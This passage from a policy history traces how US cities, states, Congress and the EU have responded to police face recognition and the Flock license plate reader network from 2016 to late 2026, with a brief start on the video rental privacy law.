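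Texas had passed a similar law in 2009, but only its attorney general could enforce it, and the state didn't bring its first case until 2022. That case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, so a law without a private right to sue can still have force, but only when an official decides to enforce it. In Illinois, private lawyers had a financial reason to look for violations. The state legislature limited damages in 2024, after the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that scanning its employees' fingerprints could cost it more than $17 billion.

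Like the 1986 law on email, this one passed quietly, before the technology had many organized defenders. It exempts government agencies, so it does not directly limit the police.

### What researchers and reporters found

Police use of face recognition drew wider attention in October 2016, when Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up*. They had sent records requests to more than 100 police agencies. They estimated that police could search the faces of 117 million American adults, about half the total, largely because at least 26 states let police search driver's license photographs. They also estimated that about one in four state and local police departments had access to face searches, a figure that Brookings (2022) still cited. In 2016, no state had a comprehensive law on police use of face recognition.

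The study measured access rather than use and relied on what the agencies chose to release, but it was good evidence of scale. The House oversight committee held a hearing in March 2017, five months after publication, and no law followed.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru shifted attention from scale to bias in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each by skin type and gender. They then had programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify each face as male or female. The programs misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

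*Gender Shades* did not test whether the programs could match a face to a name, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often a police search would suggest the wrong person. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, tested how well 189 algorithms matched faces. Brookings reports that those developed in the United States made significantly more errors on Black, Asian and Native American faces than on white faces.

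In a July 2018 test aimed at legislators, the ACLU used Rekognition, a service that Amazon was selling to police, to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default setting, which reports a match at 80 percent confidence, and that police should use a much higher threshold. The objection was reasonable, but police departments were free to keep the default.

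In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI, a little-known company, had copied more than three billion images from websites and was letting police search them. A researcher had obtained a document about the company through a public records request, so the scandal did not come from a leak. Clearview kept growing, and by 2021 it had about 10 billion images, compared with about 640 million in the FBI's databases, and had worked with over 3,100 law enforcement agencies, according to Brookings. The *Times* had reported more than 600 agencies, though the two counts may not be comparable. The ACLU sued Clearview under the Illinois law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private buyers nationwide and to Illinois police for five years.

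The wrongful arrests let critics point to specific people who had been harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours, after software wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to a picture of a man stealing watches. The *Times* published his story that June. By the end of the year it had also reported the cases of Michael Oliver, in Detroit, and Nijeer Parks, in New Jersey, who spent ten days in jail. All three are Black men. In April 2026 the ACLU counted more than a dozen such arrests, according to the campaign site Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*.

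### City bans

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use face recognition. This first big-city ban came before the Clearview story and before anyone wrongly arrested because of the technology had been publicly named, so it could not have been a response to either. The police said they were not using face recognition, and local privacy groups had already prepared a bill.

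Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed the same year, and Boston did so in June 2020, a month after the murder of George Floyd set off protests against police abuse. Portland, Oregon, banned face recognition by the city and by businesses in places open to the public. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) recounts how student activists in Pittsburgh criticized a predictive policing experiment that the city had run with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The city council responded by voting to restrict face recognition as well as predictive policing.

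State legislatures have mostly set conditions on face recognition rather than banning it. A 2020 Washington State law requires a warrant or court order for continuous surveillance or real-time identification, as well as testing and accountability reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The law restricts some uses and gives the others a legal basis. Microsoft supported it, and the senator who sponsored it worked for the company.

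Companies also acted on their own. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM stopped selling face recognition to police in June 2020, some of them only temporarily. The drugstore chain Rite Aid, which had used it in over 200 stores, stopped after a Reuters investigation that year. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, acting under existing law, banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years.

### Ordinances that require approval before purchase

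Some cities went further and regulated how police acquire any surveillance tool. The ACLU, the NAACP and other national groups began promoting these laws in 2016, according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. Under the model ordinance, police must apply to the city council before they adopt a new tool, and the council must refuse unless police persuade it, after public consultation, that the tool is worthwhile. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* argues that such rules are necessary because federal antiterrorism grants let departments buy equipment without local debate.

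An approval ordinance, like a sunset clause, requires an agency to win a vote to get what it wants, so critics can object without waiting for a scandal. Rubinstein's *Privacy Localism* attributes the rise of city privacy laws partly to the failure of Congress and state legislatures to act, and partly to demands for police reform. Police do not always resist these ordinances. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the police commissioner backed the city's ordinance after two years of negotiation, according to The Appeal. Adoption has been slow. S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat* counted 15 jurisdictions with such ordinances in February 2020, and Criminal Legal News reported 18 in September 2021.

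Seattle's first surveillance ordinance covered only equipment, so police bought Geofeedia, a software tool for monitoring social media, without review, according to Government Technology. The council closed that gap in 2017. City staff went through hundreds of technologies and cut the list of those needing approval to 29. For each one, a department writes a surveillance impact report, which takes six to seven months.

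In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied this process and compared it with those in five other cities. They found that the city employees who carried out the ordinance did not consider any of the tools on the list to be algorithmic systems. The employees focused on what data each tool collected and what that meant for privacy. Yet several of the tools relied on machine learning, including face recognition and software that reads text in images (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, 2019).

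The ordinance covered the face recognition software, which was on the list. But a review limited to data collection can approve a tool without anyone asking how often it is wrong, or about whom. Young and her colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more finely between types of information system and that cities add a risk assessment to their reviews. Their evidence comes mainly from one city's staff and concerns how people classified the tools, not whether the tools did harm.

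Katell and colleagues then built a flowchart and a questionnaire to help people recognize such systems. They had expected government employees to be the main users, but a civil rights organization persuaded them to design the materials for community organizers. Technical terms easily overwhelmed the organizers. If the people who are supposed to raise the alarm have trouble recognizing an algorithm, fire-alarm oversight will be weak for this kind of software.

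Review doesn't often end in refusal either, and an approval process can turn into a series of small authorizing laws. In February 2023, Seattle's council unanimously approved six police technologies, although residents complained that it had ignored their concerns (Oron, 2023, *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*).

### Retreats, and Europe's limits

Some places have since loosened their bans. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, when murders were rising. Virginia effectively barred its local police from using face recognition in 2021, then passed a law authorizing it the next year. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, after a bill to make it permanent failed.

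When a ban on a surveillance technology is about to expire, as in California, the technology's critics must find the votes to renew it. In the fight over Section 702, supporters of surveillance needed the votes, because the expiring law authorized it. A sunset clause therefore helps whichever side prefers having no law.

Police have also gotten around local limits on face recognition. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, two cities with bans, had asked other police agencies to run face searches for them. In 2025 it revealed that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, though the city's rules did not permit this.

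The European Union chose a partial ban. In October 2021 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against mass police use of face recognition in public places. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for three purposes: finding missing people or victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law.

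The EU's AI Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is Clearview's method. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The act restricts live face recognition, the use people find most alarming, more tightly than searches of recorded footage, which police do more often.

### Immigration agents and Mobile Fortify

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns the person's biographical details and any deportation order (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Agents also search plate reader data from local police.

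The app uses the same matching service that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses at airports. There, CBP may keep a US citizen's photograph for up to 12 hours, and citizens can opt out. ICE keeps every photograph for 15 years and does not have to offer an opt-out, according to the Congressional Research Service. ICE has scanned citizens, and one says in a lawsuit that agents in Minnesota detained him after repeatedly trying to scan his face.

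Federal agents used the app during a large operation in Minnesota early in 2026, which Minneapolis officials estimate involved 4,000 arrests (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*). In 2021, Minneapolis had banned its police from using face recognition, but a city ban does not bind federal agents.

ICE plans to give a second app to local police who work with it, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. The app would search more than 250 million records and show the officer an instruction either not to detain the person for ICE or to contact ICE with a reference code, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

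Democrats in Congress have tried most of the available forms of scrutiny. In September 2025 three senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify and to answer questions about it. ICE had not responded by November, according to FedScoop. *Hearing on ICE use of Technology and Personal Data* (Franzblau, 2026) reports that a "shadow hearing" on ICE's technology took place in Congress in July 2026. Members of the minority party hold these events when they cannot schedule an official hearing, and they cannot compel anyone to testify at them.

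A January 2026 bill would confine mobile face scans to ports of entry, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*. A February bill would forbid ICE and CBP to use the technology at all and require them to delete the data they have collected, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. A June bill would pause certain Homeland Security surveillance contracts until public audits are complete. It went to a subcommittee on July 7, according to LegiScan's *DHS Surveillance Technology Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026).

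The broadest national bill is the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The 2020 version would have immediately and indefinitely stopped federal use of the technology and withheld certain grants from police in places without a similar ban, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). Its sponsors introduced it on June 25, 2020, one day after the *Times* published Williams's story, so they must have drafted it beforehand, as Kingdon's framework would predict. They reintroduced it in 2021, 2023, and September 2026.

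The 2026 version covers identification by voice and gait as well as by face, and only a later act of Congress could lift the prohibition, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). It would also keep unlawfully collected biometric evidence out of court and give people a right to sue similar to the one that made the Illinois law effective.

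### Erie County and the shoppers

While federal bills stalled, Erie County in western New York, which includes Buffalo, passed one of the country's strictest limits on business use of face recognition. On May 26, 2026, it prohibited businesses from collecting, using, keeping or selling biometric data, with fines of up to $5,000 a day (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). A 2021 New York City law requires businesses to post signs when they collect such data. In January 2026, signs at a Wegmans supermarket in Manhattan told customers that the company collected data on their faces, voices and eyes (Guerrero, 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*).

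A modest disclosure rule in one place caused the alarm that led to a ban in another, without a data leak or a famous victim. Fear of immigration agents also contributed to the ban, since some residents worried that the government would obtain the stores' data, yet the county's law exempts government agencies. In New York City itself, 26 of the 51 council members supported a similar bill by August, the most since it was first introduced in 2023.

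### Why cities acted and Congress did not

Part of the contrast between local and national action comes from the number of governments, since the United States has about 19,500 city and town governments and only one Congress. In January 2021, S.T.O.P. counted at least 25 localities, or about 0.1 percent, with limits on police surveillance or oversight of it, and not all of those had banned face recognition. Nearly all local governments, like Congress, took no action. The few councils that acted seem to have done so because they had organized privacy groups and little to lose.

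San Francisco and Boston banned face recognition, which their police said they were not using. Detroit's police did use it, and two of the first three publicly known wrongful arrests happened there. The Detroit council extended the software contract in September 2020. It later passed a law requiring transparency when the city buys surveillance equipment. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) links that law to concern about face recognition. In 2024 the city settled with Williams and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Detroit had the clearest scandal but only set conditions on the technology, while cities with no local scandal banned it. This supports Regan's emphasis on organized users over any theory based on scandal.

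Congress's position is more like Detroit's than San Francisco's, because a federal ban would take away a tool that agencies already use. By 2021, about 20 of the 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers used face recognition, according to Brookings.

Partisanship alone does not explain why the moratorium bill has stalled. Its sponsors are Democrats, joined at times by the independent Bernie Sanders, and Republicans have controlled Congress since 2025. But the bill also failed to advance in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. The best opportunity may have come in 2019, when Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman of the House oversight committee, and Jim Jordan, its senior Republican, both called for limits on the technology. Cummings died that October, and the pandemic soon dominated Congress's agenda. It is impossible to know whether the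 two men could have agreed on a text.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that disagreement over what "face recognition" covers is another obstacle. One bill before the current Congress would include software that infers emotions, while another is limited to identification. A carelessly worded ban might outlaw unlocking a phone with one's face. Despite these problems, city councils have written definitions that Congress could copy.

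How critics presented the problem may have mattered more. From 2018 on they stressed errors and bias, which made the news, but defenders of the technology could easily answer by proposing better software and a human check on each match. The errors have not gone away. In a 2023 study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, 99 percent of the statistical models of 158 systems showed higher similarity scores for lighter-skinned people. But an argument about accuracy supports testing requirements, like those in a bill introduced in July 2025, more than a ban. The senators who wrote to ICE seem to have recognized this, since they argued that even perfectly accurate tools would threaten privacy and free speech.

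Congress also faced no adverse court ruling or expiring statute, the pressures that helped produce its wiretap and phone records laws. Britain offers a partial test of a ruling's effect. In 2020 its Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police rewrote their policies and continued using the technology. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a national law with new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The six-year gap makes it hard to attribute the law to the ruling alone, but the announcement presents the law as a way to let police keep using the technology.

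## License plate readers: quiet spread, then a backlash

People began objecting to face recognition within days of its first big public trial by American police, but license plate readers, which record far more people, spread for about 25 years after 1998 with little argument. In 2026 they became one of the most disputed police tools in the country. Between two YouGov surveys about a year apart, opposition to police use of the cameras rose from 33 to 46 percent and support fell from 45 to 38 percent, according to Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026). City officials and governors have imposed most of the new limits, and legislatures relatively few.

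### Slow growth and a few early laws

Police departments and sheriffs bought license plate readers one agency at a time, often with federal grants, so nobody had to vote on a national system. Every police department serving more than a million people reports using them, compared with about 22 percent of all departments, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures cited by the Congressional Research Service.

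A few states set limits early. By 2010 New Hampshire had barred most surveillance of cars on its highways, and Maine required police to delete most scans after 21 days. Arkansas, Utah and Vermont passed laws in 2013.

Advocacy groups noticed the cameras early too. EFF has worked to expose the harms of these systems since 2012, according to Schwartz and Alajaji. That July, ACLU affiliates in 38 states sent records requests to nearly 600 police agencies, and a year later the ACLU published the results as *You Are Being Tracked*. It reported that police were storing the movements of millions of innocent drivers and that few departments had strict rules. In Maryland, only 47 of every million scans pointed to a stolen car, a wanted person or another serious matter.

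The ACLU's report appeared about six weeks after Snowden's first disclosures, when surveillance was front-page news. Little changed, probably because the report showed what police could do with the cameras but had few examples of misuse, which makes it a warning and not a scandal by the definitions used here.

Federal agencies lost and then regained access to plate data without a vote in Congress. In February 2014 the secretary of homeland security canceled a plan for a national plate database a day after *The Washington Post* reported on it. In 2018 ICE bought access to a private company's database instead.

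By September 2023, 23 states had enacted some law on the cameras, according to Washington Senate Democrats (2026). NCSL counted about as many at the end of 2025, so probably few new states passed laws in between, while the cameras were multiplying.

### One company builds a network

Garrett Langley and his partners founded Flock Safety in Atlanta in 2017. They sold cameras first to homeowners' associations and then to police. A Flock camera can run on solar power and costs roughly $3,000 a year to rent, so a small town could put up several without a large purchase.

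Other vendors also pooled data, but Flock made sharing a normal part of police work. A department could share its camera data with particular agencies, its whole state or the whole country. To search nationwide, it had to share its own data in return. An officer in one town could then look for a car in thousands of others.

Flock's software logged every search, with the time and the reason the officer had typed. Each department also received a log of outside searches of its cameras, so one small town's records could show what police all over the country had been looking for.

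No government agency publishes a yearly count of the cameras, and the available figures measure different things. In May 2025 a Texas officer's nationwide search covered more than 83,000 Flock cameras. A year later EPIC (2026) still gave a total of more than 80,000, which was probably out of date. By September 2026 the volunteers' map had more than 135,000 plate readers of all makes, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026). At least 108,000 of them were Flock's. The company says it has 120,000.

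Joshua Michael, a security researcher, counted more than 170,000 using location data from a Flock system. He pulled the data through an access token exposed on the company's website, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*. This is the closest thing to a leak in the history of plate readers, but Michael published his map on September 23, 2026, after the backlash had peaked.

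### 2025: the search logs come out

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had run thousands of Flock searches for immigration agents or with an apparent immigration purpose. Researchers had obtained the search log from the police department in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. Two days later the site reported that a Texas sheriff's officer had searched for a woman on cameras nationwide, including in states where abortion is legal, and had given the reason as "had an abortion". The sheriff said the woman's family had feared for her safety, but records EFF later obtained showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation.

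Unlike the 2013 report, these stories had specific dates and identifiable people. They also gave immigrants' advocates and supporters of abortion rights a reason to care about a police tool that neither group had paid much attention to. In August 2025 Flock paused pilot programs that had given federal agencies access to its network.

At least 16 states considered laws on license plate readers in 2025, and Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them. Bills in at least ten other states did not advance, according to Virginia Mercury. The May stories cannot have caused the three laws, because the legislatures had finished work on them before the stories appeared. Arkansas limited state agencies and parking enforcement to keeping data for 150 days, and Virginia limited police to 21 days.

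California was the first real test of whether the stories would produce a law. That September, its legislature approved a bill requiring police to delete some data within 60 days and undergo random state audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October, writing that it "does not strike the delicate balance" between privacy and public safety.

Opponents did better in small places. The Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm that is suing over license plate readers, persuaded an Arkansas city to move a camera that photographed a family every time they left home. Residents of Scarsdale, New York, got their village to cancel its contract.

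### January to July 2026: many bills, few laws

Most state legislatures meet early in the year, so 2026 was the first session in which most could respond to the 2025 stories. By mid-May, lawmakers in 35 states had proposed nearly 100 bills. That was more than twice as many states as in 2025, but NCSL's list of states with a plate reader law grew by only six during the year. Roughly one in five or six of the states that considered a bill passed one, about the same share as in 2025. The 2026 share may be somewhat higher, because the six do not include states that amended an older law.

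Washington State passed the most detailed of the new laws in March. By then more than 80 of its cities had contracts with plate reader companies. According to the Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026), the bill responded to worries that immigration agents could obtain data that state law forbade local police to share with them, and that cities were receiving large numbers of public records requests for the data. In November 2025 a county judge had ruled that the cameras' images were public records.

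The cities therefore also wanted a statute, much as prosecutors had after *Berger*. The statute they got exempts plate data from the state's public records act. In return, police must delete most scans after 21 days, may not use them for immigration enforcement, and may not collect them around schools, courts, food banks, places of worship or certain clinics. Agencies must audit their own searches every year. Willful misuse is a crime, and people harmed by violations can sue.

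Lobbying widened the ways Washington police could use license plate readers. In January the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) limited their use in criminal investigations mainly to felonies and stolen cars. After more than 80 mayors signed a letter of protest, the House added gross misdemeanors, which include drunk driving and stalking. Critics still considered the permitted uses too broad and the 21-day limit on keeping data too long, according to Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026).

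A Colorado bill went further and would have required a warrant before officials could search historical plate data. Its two sponsors announced on April 29 that it would not move forward that year, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported the bill. Washington's law requires a warrant for plate data held by private companies, but police can search their own data without one. The warrant requirement may be the sticking point, as it has been in the fight over Section 702, though two states are not much evidence.

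Congress also began to take an interest in May, when Representatives Scott Perry, a Republican, and Chuy García, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to a highway bill that would have banned plate readers for any purpose except tolls. More than 40 groups supported it, noting that the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on nationwide access to plate data. In July Representative Tim Burchett, a Republican, introduced a bill to keep federal agencies from buying or using the cameras. However, The Washington Times (2026) reported that no bill then in Congress would have banned them outright.

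In Los Angeles, the complaint was partly about accuracy. A city audit released in July found that about a third of the vehicles Flock's cameras flagged as stolen were not stolen. Police investigated 161 owners over two months because of these errors. The police department declined to renew its contract, but the reason it gave was that Flock's terms let the company own the data. The city's police commission also decided that any new contract would need public input and a commission vote, a requirement similar to the approval ordinances some cities had already adopted.

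### August 2026

Reports of officers using the cameras to follow women had accumulated for years. By April the Institute for Justice had found at least 14 cases of officers tracking romantic interests, most since 2024. By early September *The Washington Post* had found more than 70, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). Much of the increase probably came from reporters looking harder. The Institute for Justice had warned that its count was too low, because officers often enter vague or false reasons for their searches.

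Several of the worst cases became public within weeks of each other. Authorities in Kentucky arrested an officer accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony charges. Hundreds of people protested outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta, and vandals in at least 36 states had damaged cameras, sawing down or shooting at some of them.

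More than 90 cities and counties ended Flock contracts in August, according to Secure Justice, a privacy group that has recorded more than 200 terminations since 2021 (Smalley, 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*). CalMatters cites the same group for more than 200 terminations in August alone, probably confusing the monthly figure with the total. Even by the lower count, almost half of the recorded terminations came in that month.

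These decisions did not always reduce surveillance. Some departments left Flock and signed with another plate reader company, and elsewhere the old contract still had months to run.

Two Republican governors then acted within days of each other. On August 28, Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. *The Texas Tribune* was about to report that a state agency had quietly used $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for a camera network. In Florida, Ron DeSantis said a drive to a roadside store was "none of the government's damn business", and on August 31 his transportation department revoked the permits for plate readers on state highways. Its memo cited the "exponential increase" in cameras and "concerning reports of misuse" (Coster 2026, *Florida bans highway license-plate readers as backlash over surveillance spreads*).

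EFF (2026) concluded that a governor can curtail mass surveillance almost immediately. But both orders are narrow. Texas towns can still buy cameras with their own money, and Florida towns can still put them on local streets, though several Florida sheriffs gave up Flock entirely. Such orders are also easy to reverse. DeSantis is about to leave office, and his successor could issue new permits without asking the legislature.

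Legislative calendars help explain why governors and councils acted when legislatures did not. By August most state legislatures had finished for the year, and the Texas Legislature had no regular session in 2026. City councils meet all year and can end a contract with a single vote or by declining to renew it.

California's legislature was still in session, but it failed to pass a bill for the fifth year in a row. Senate Bill 1013 would have let police search plate data only to find suspects or missing people, limited sharing with national databases, and required the attorney general to conduct random audits. Its author had already dropped a requirement that police delete data after 30 days, and instead required them to archive it after 60 days and get a warrant for most later searches. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions still opposed the bill. It passed the Senate, but the Assembly's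 majority leader, Cecilia Aguilar-Curry, stopped it before a floor vote on August 31, the last day of the session.

Contrary to what Culpepper would predict, police groups in California got their way at the height of the national outcry, though at a stage where no legislator had to vote in public. California also shows that a law may achieve little without enforcement. The state bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but a 2020 state audit found violations, and since June 2024 the attorney general has contacted 18 agencies about possible or known violations.

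### Congress in the fall, and after

In the first week of September, Representatives Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, both Republicans, introduced the Flock-Off Act, with cosponsors including four other Republicans and Ro Khanna, a Democrat. The bill would bar federal money for plate readers except at the border or for tolls. Burlison said in announcing it that it would also end federal funding for biometric surveillance cameras. Face recognition bills had stalled for years, so their supporters gained something from the anger over plate readers. Another Republican bill, from Representative Keith Self, would require federal agents to get a warrant before searching plate data held by state or local police.

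Later that month Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on the cameras, which is the third step on the scale of outcomes. Lindsey Isaacs of Florida testified, often in tears, that she had spent 13 days in jail because her car was the same model as one police were looking for. Hawley then introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act, which would limit data storage to 10 days, require written approval before each search, and bar companies from adding face recognition to the cameras.

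Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed on October 2 with the Ban Flock Act. It would stop federal agencies from using plate readers or their data, except for tolls, and would let people sue the federal government over violations. State and local governments would lose certain federal grants unless they prohibited plate readers. A city willing to lose the grants could keep its cameras, so the bill would not ban them outright despite its name, as Ludwig (2026) explains in *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*.

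The ACLU welcomed the interest from both parties but wanted Congress to agree on a single bill, preferably a ban. So far the parties have agreed on the problem but not on the text of a bill, as happened with face recognition in 2019. Neither bill had become law by early December.

Local governments kept acting after the elections. Columbus will let its Flock contract expire on December 25, and Santa Fe County has added limits on surveillance technology, according to headlines collected in DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a newsletter from opponents of the cameras. Flock had about 1,600 employees before October, when it reduced staff by 18 percent through voluntary departures. On December 2 it announced it would lay off about 28 percent of those remaining, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). Together the two cuts remove about two-fifths of the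 workforce. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April.

### The case for the cameras

Police say plate readers help them find stolen cars and missing people and solve serious crimes. In one year in California, the cameras helped catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers, and helped convict a man who had started a wildfire, according to CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026). When investigators have only a description or a partial plate from a witness, a search can turn it into a short list of cars. Police also want to keep older scans, because a suspect in a cold case may not emerge for years.

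Flock claims its technology has helped solve about one million crimes and reunite some 10,000 missing people with their families, according to Rankin's *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026). "Helped" is a broad term, and the claim does not show how many of these cases police would have solved anyway. Still, the individual cases are real, and nobody in the debate seriously argues that the cameras are useless.

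Mitchell Davis III, an Illinois police chief who leads a national organization of Black police executives, thinks removing license plate readers would be a huge mistake. He would set proper guidelines and punish misuse, which is close to what Washington State did and to Hawley's bill.

In August Flock changed its default storage period from 30 days to seven and added an "Evidence Mode" to preserve data for active investigations. It also plans to sell products that protect its cameras from abuse. The Institute for Justice dismissed the August changes as "window dressing" because each police department still chooses how long to keep its data and audits its own searches. The new default matters because many departments never change one, but a department that wants to keep data for 30 days still can.

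### Why the backlash came when it did

Scale alone does not explain the backlash well. The cameras multiplied for years while the number of states with laws hardly moved, and no increase in cameras in 2025 or 2026 stands out as a turning point. But the scandals did depend partly on scale. The Texas abortion search alarmed people in other states because it reached their cameras too, and Hawley said at the hearing that what makes the networks unique is that "they're all linked together". Baumgartner's sandpile model also remains possible, since it allows for a long buildup with no visible effect, and evidence from a single case probably could not rule it out.

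The audit logs are the most convincing explanation for the backlash. They made searches visible to anyone who could obtain the records, which fire-alarm oversight had lacked. With the logs, prosecutors could say that an officer had searched for one woman 2,000 times, not merely that she felt followed. EFF analyzed millions of logged searches and found police using the readers to check whether pupils lived in a school's district, vet people's backgrounds and pursue noise complaints.

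Hemisphere's users kept it out of court papers, whereas Flock's customers created a searchable record of their own conduct and sent copies to thousands of other agencies. EFF, in *Open Records Laws Reveal ALPRs’ Sprawling Surveillance* (2026), objects to the state laws that now close such records to the public. Washington's statute closes the plate data to the public but leaves some room to release the search logs, with identifying details partly redacted.

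The campaign was easier because one vendor, Flock, dominated the market. Its name was short enough to put on a T-shirt, as one Senate candidate in Florida did, and opponents could follow one company's contracts and protest at its conference. But Flock already dominated the market before 2026, so its dominance explains the form of the backlash better than the timing. The focus on Flock also protected rivals such as Motorola and Axon, whose products work much the same way, though the bills in Congress would apply to all of them.

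The cameras' visibility helped in a similar way. Volunteers could map the cameras, and residents could ask a council to remove the one on their corner, which nobody can do with a phone-record database. But the cameras were just as visible in 2015, so visibility cannot explain the timing either.

The timing of the backlash fits immigration politics. The Trump administration's enforcement campaign began in 2025, the first big stories that year were about searches run for immigration agents, and Washington and Connecticut both banned that use in their 2026 laws. But immigration politics explains Texas and Florida poorly, since their governors support the campaign. Conservatives there objected to government overreach. *Reason* quotes a *Vox* writer who made the same distinction and said critics on the left linked the cameras to immigration enforcement, racist policing and abortion.

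This wide range of objections kept the cameras from becoming a party issue, which made it safer for politicians to oppose them. In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor supported a ban. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate said in April that he didn't know what Flock cameras were, and by September he was promising to pause state funding for them. Rhode Island's governor halted new installations weeks before his primary. The November 2026 elections gave hundreds of candidates a reason to take a position that summer, whereas the ACLU's report had come out in an off year. The election seems to explain the August peak better than it explains the start of the backlash in 2025.

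Unease about AI is the hardest explanation to test. Plate readers used software to read characters long before anyone called it AI, but opponents now call them AI cameras. DeSantis warned of a "digital AI surveillance state", and Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026) presents the bill as a response to "AI-powered surveillance cameras". Analysts told ABC News and the Associated Press that the backlash draws on wider discontent with AI and data centers. This is plausible but rests on their impressions. Support for the cameras fell over the same year that stories of police officers stalking people multiplied, and those stories would have been damaging even if nobody had mentioned AI.

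Most state legislatures, including Texas's, meet again in early 2027. They will be the first to convene since the August peak, and several of those states will have governors who campaigned against the cameras. If they pass no more laws than legislatures passed in 2026, the outcry will have changed contracts and elections much more than statutes.

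## Comparing the cases: scandal, leak, salience and scale

In 2013 at least eight states passed laws on police drones, which few departments were flying, while three passed laws on license plate readers, which were already recording millions of drivers. Comparisons like this test the triggers better than a single history can, because an explanation has to fit both outcomes. The histories of wiretapping, phone records, face recognition and plate readers provide fourteen episodes to compare. Five shorter cases add combinations that those histories lack, such as a law against an unfinished system.

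### Video rental records

In September 1987, during Senate hearings on Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, a Washington weekly profiled him using the titles of 146 films his family had rented. According to EBSCO's *Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA)*, the reporter got the list from the video store after learning that Bork saw no implied right to privacy in the Constitution. Senator Alan Simpson, a Republican, told his colleagues that the article "seems more real than anything I know about the right to privacy".

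A House member introduced a bill within four weeks. Two Democratic and two Republican senators sponsored the version that became law in November 1988. The law bars video stores from revealing what a customer rented, with narrow exceptions, and lets customers sue.

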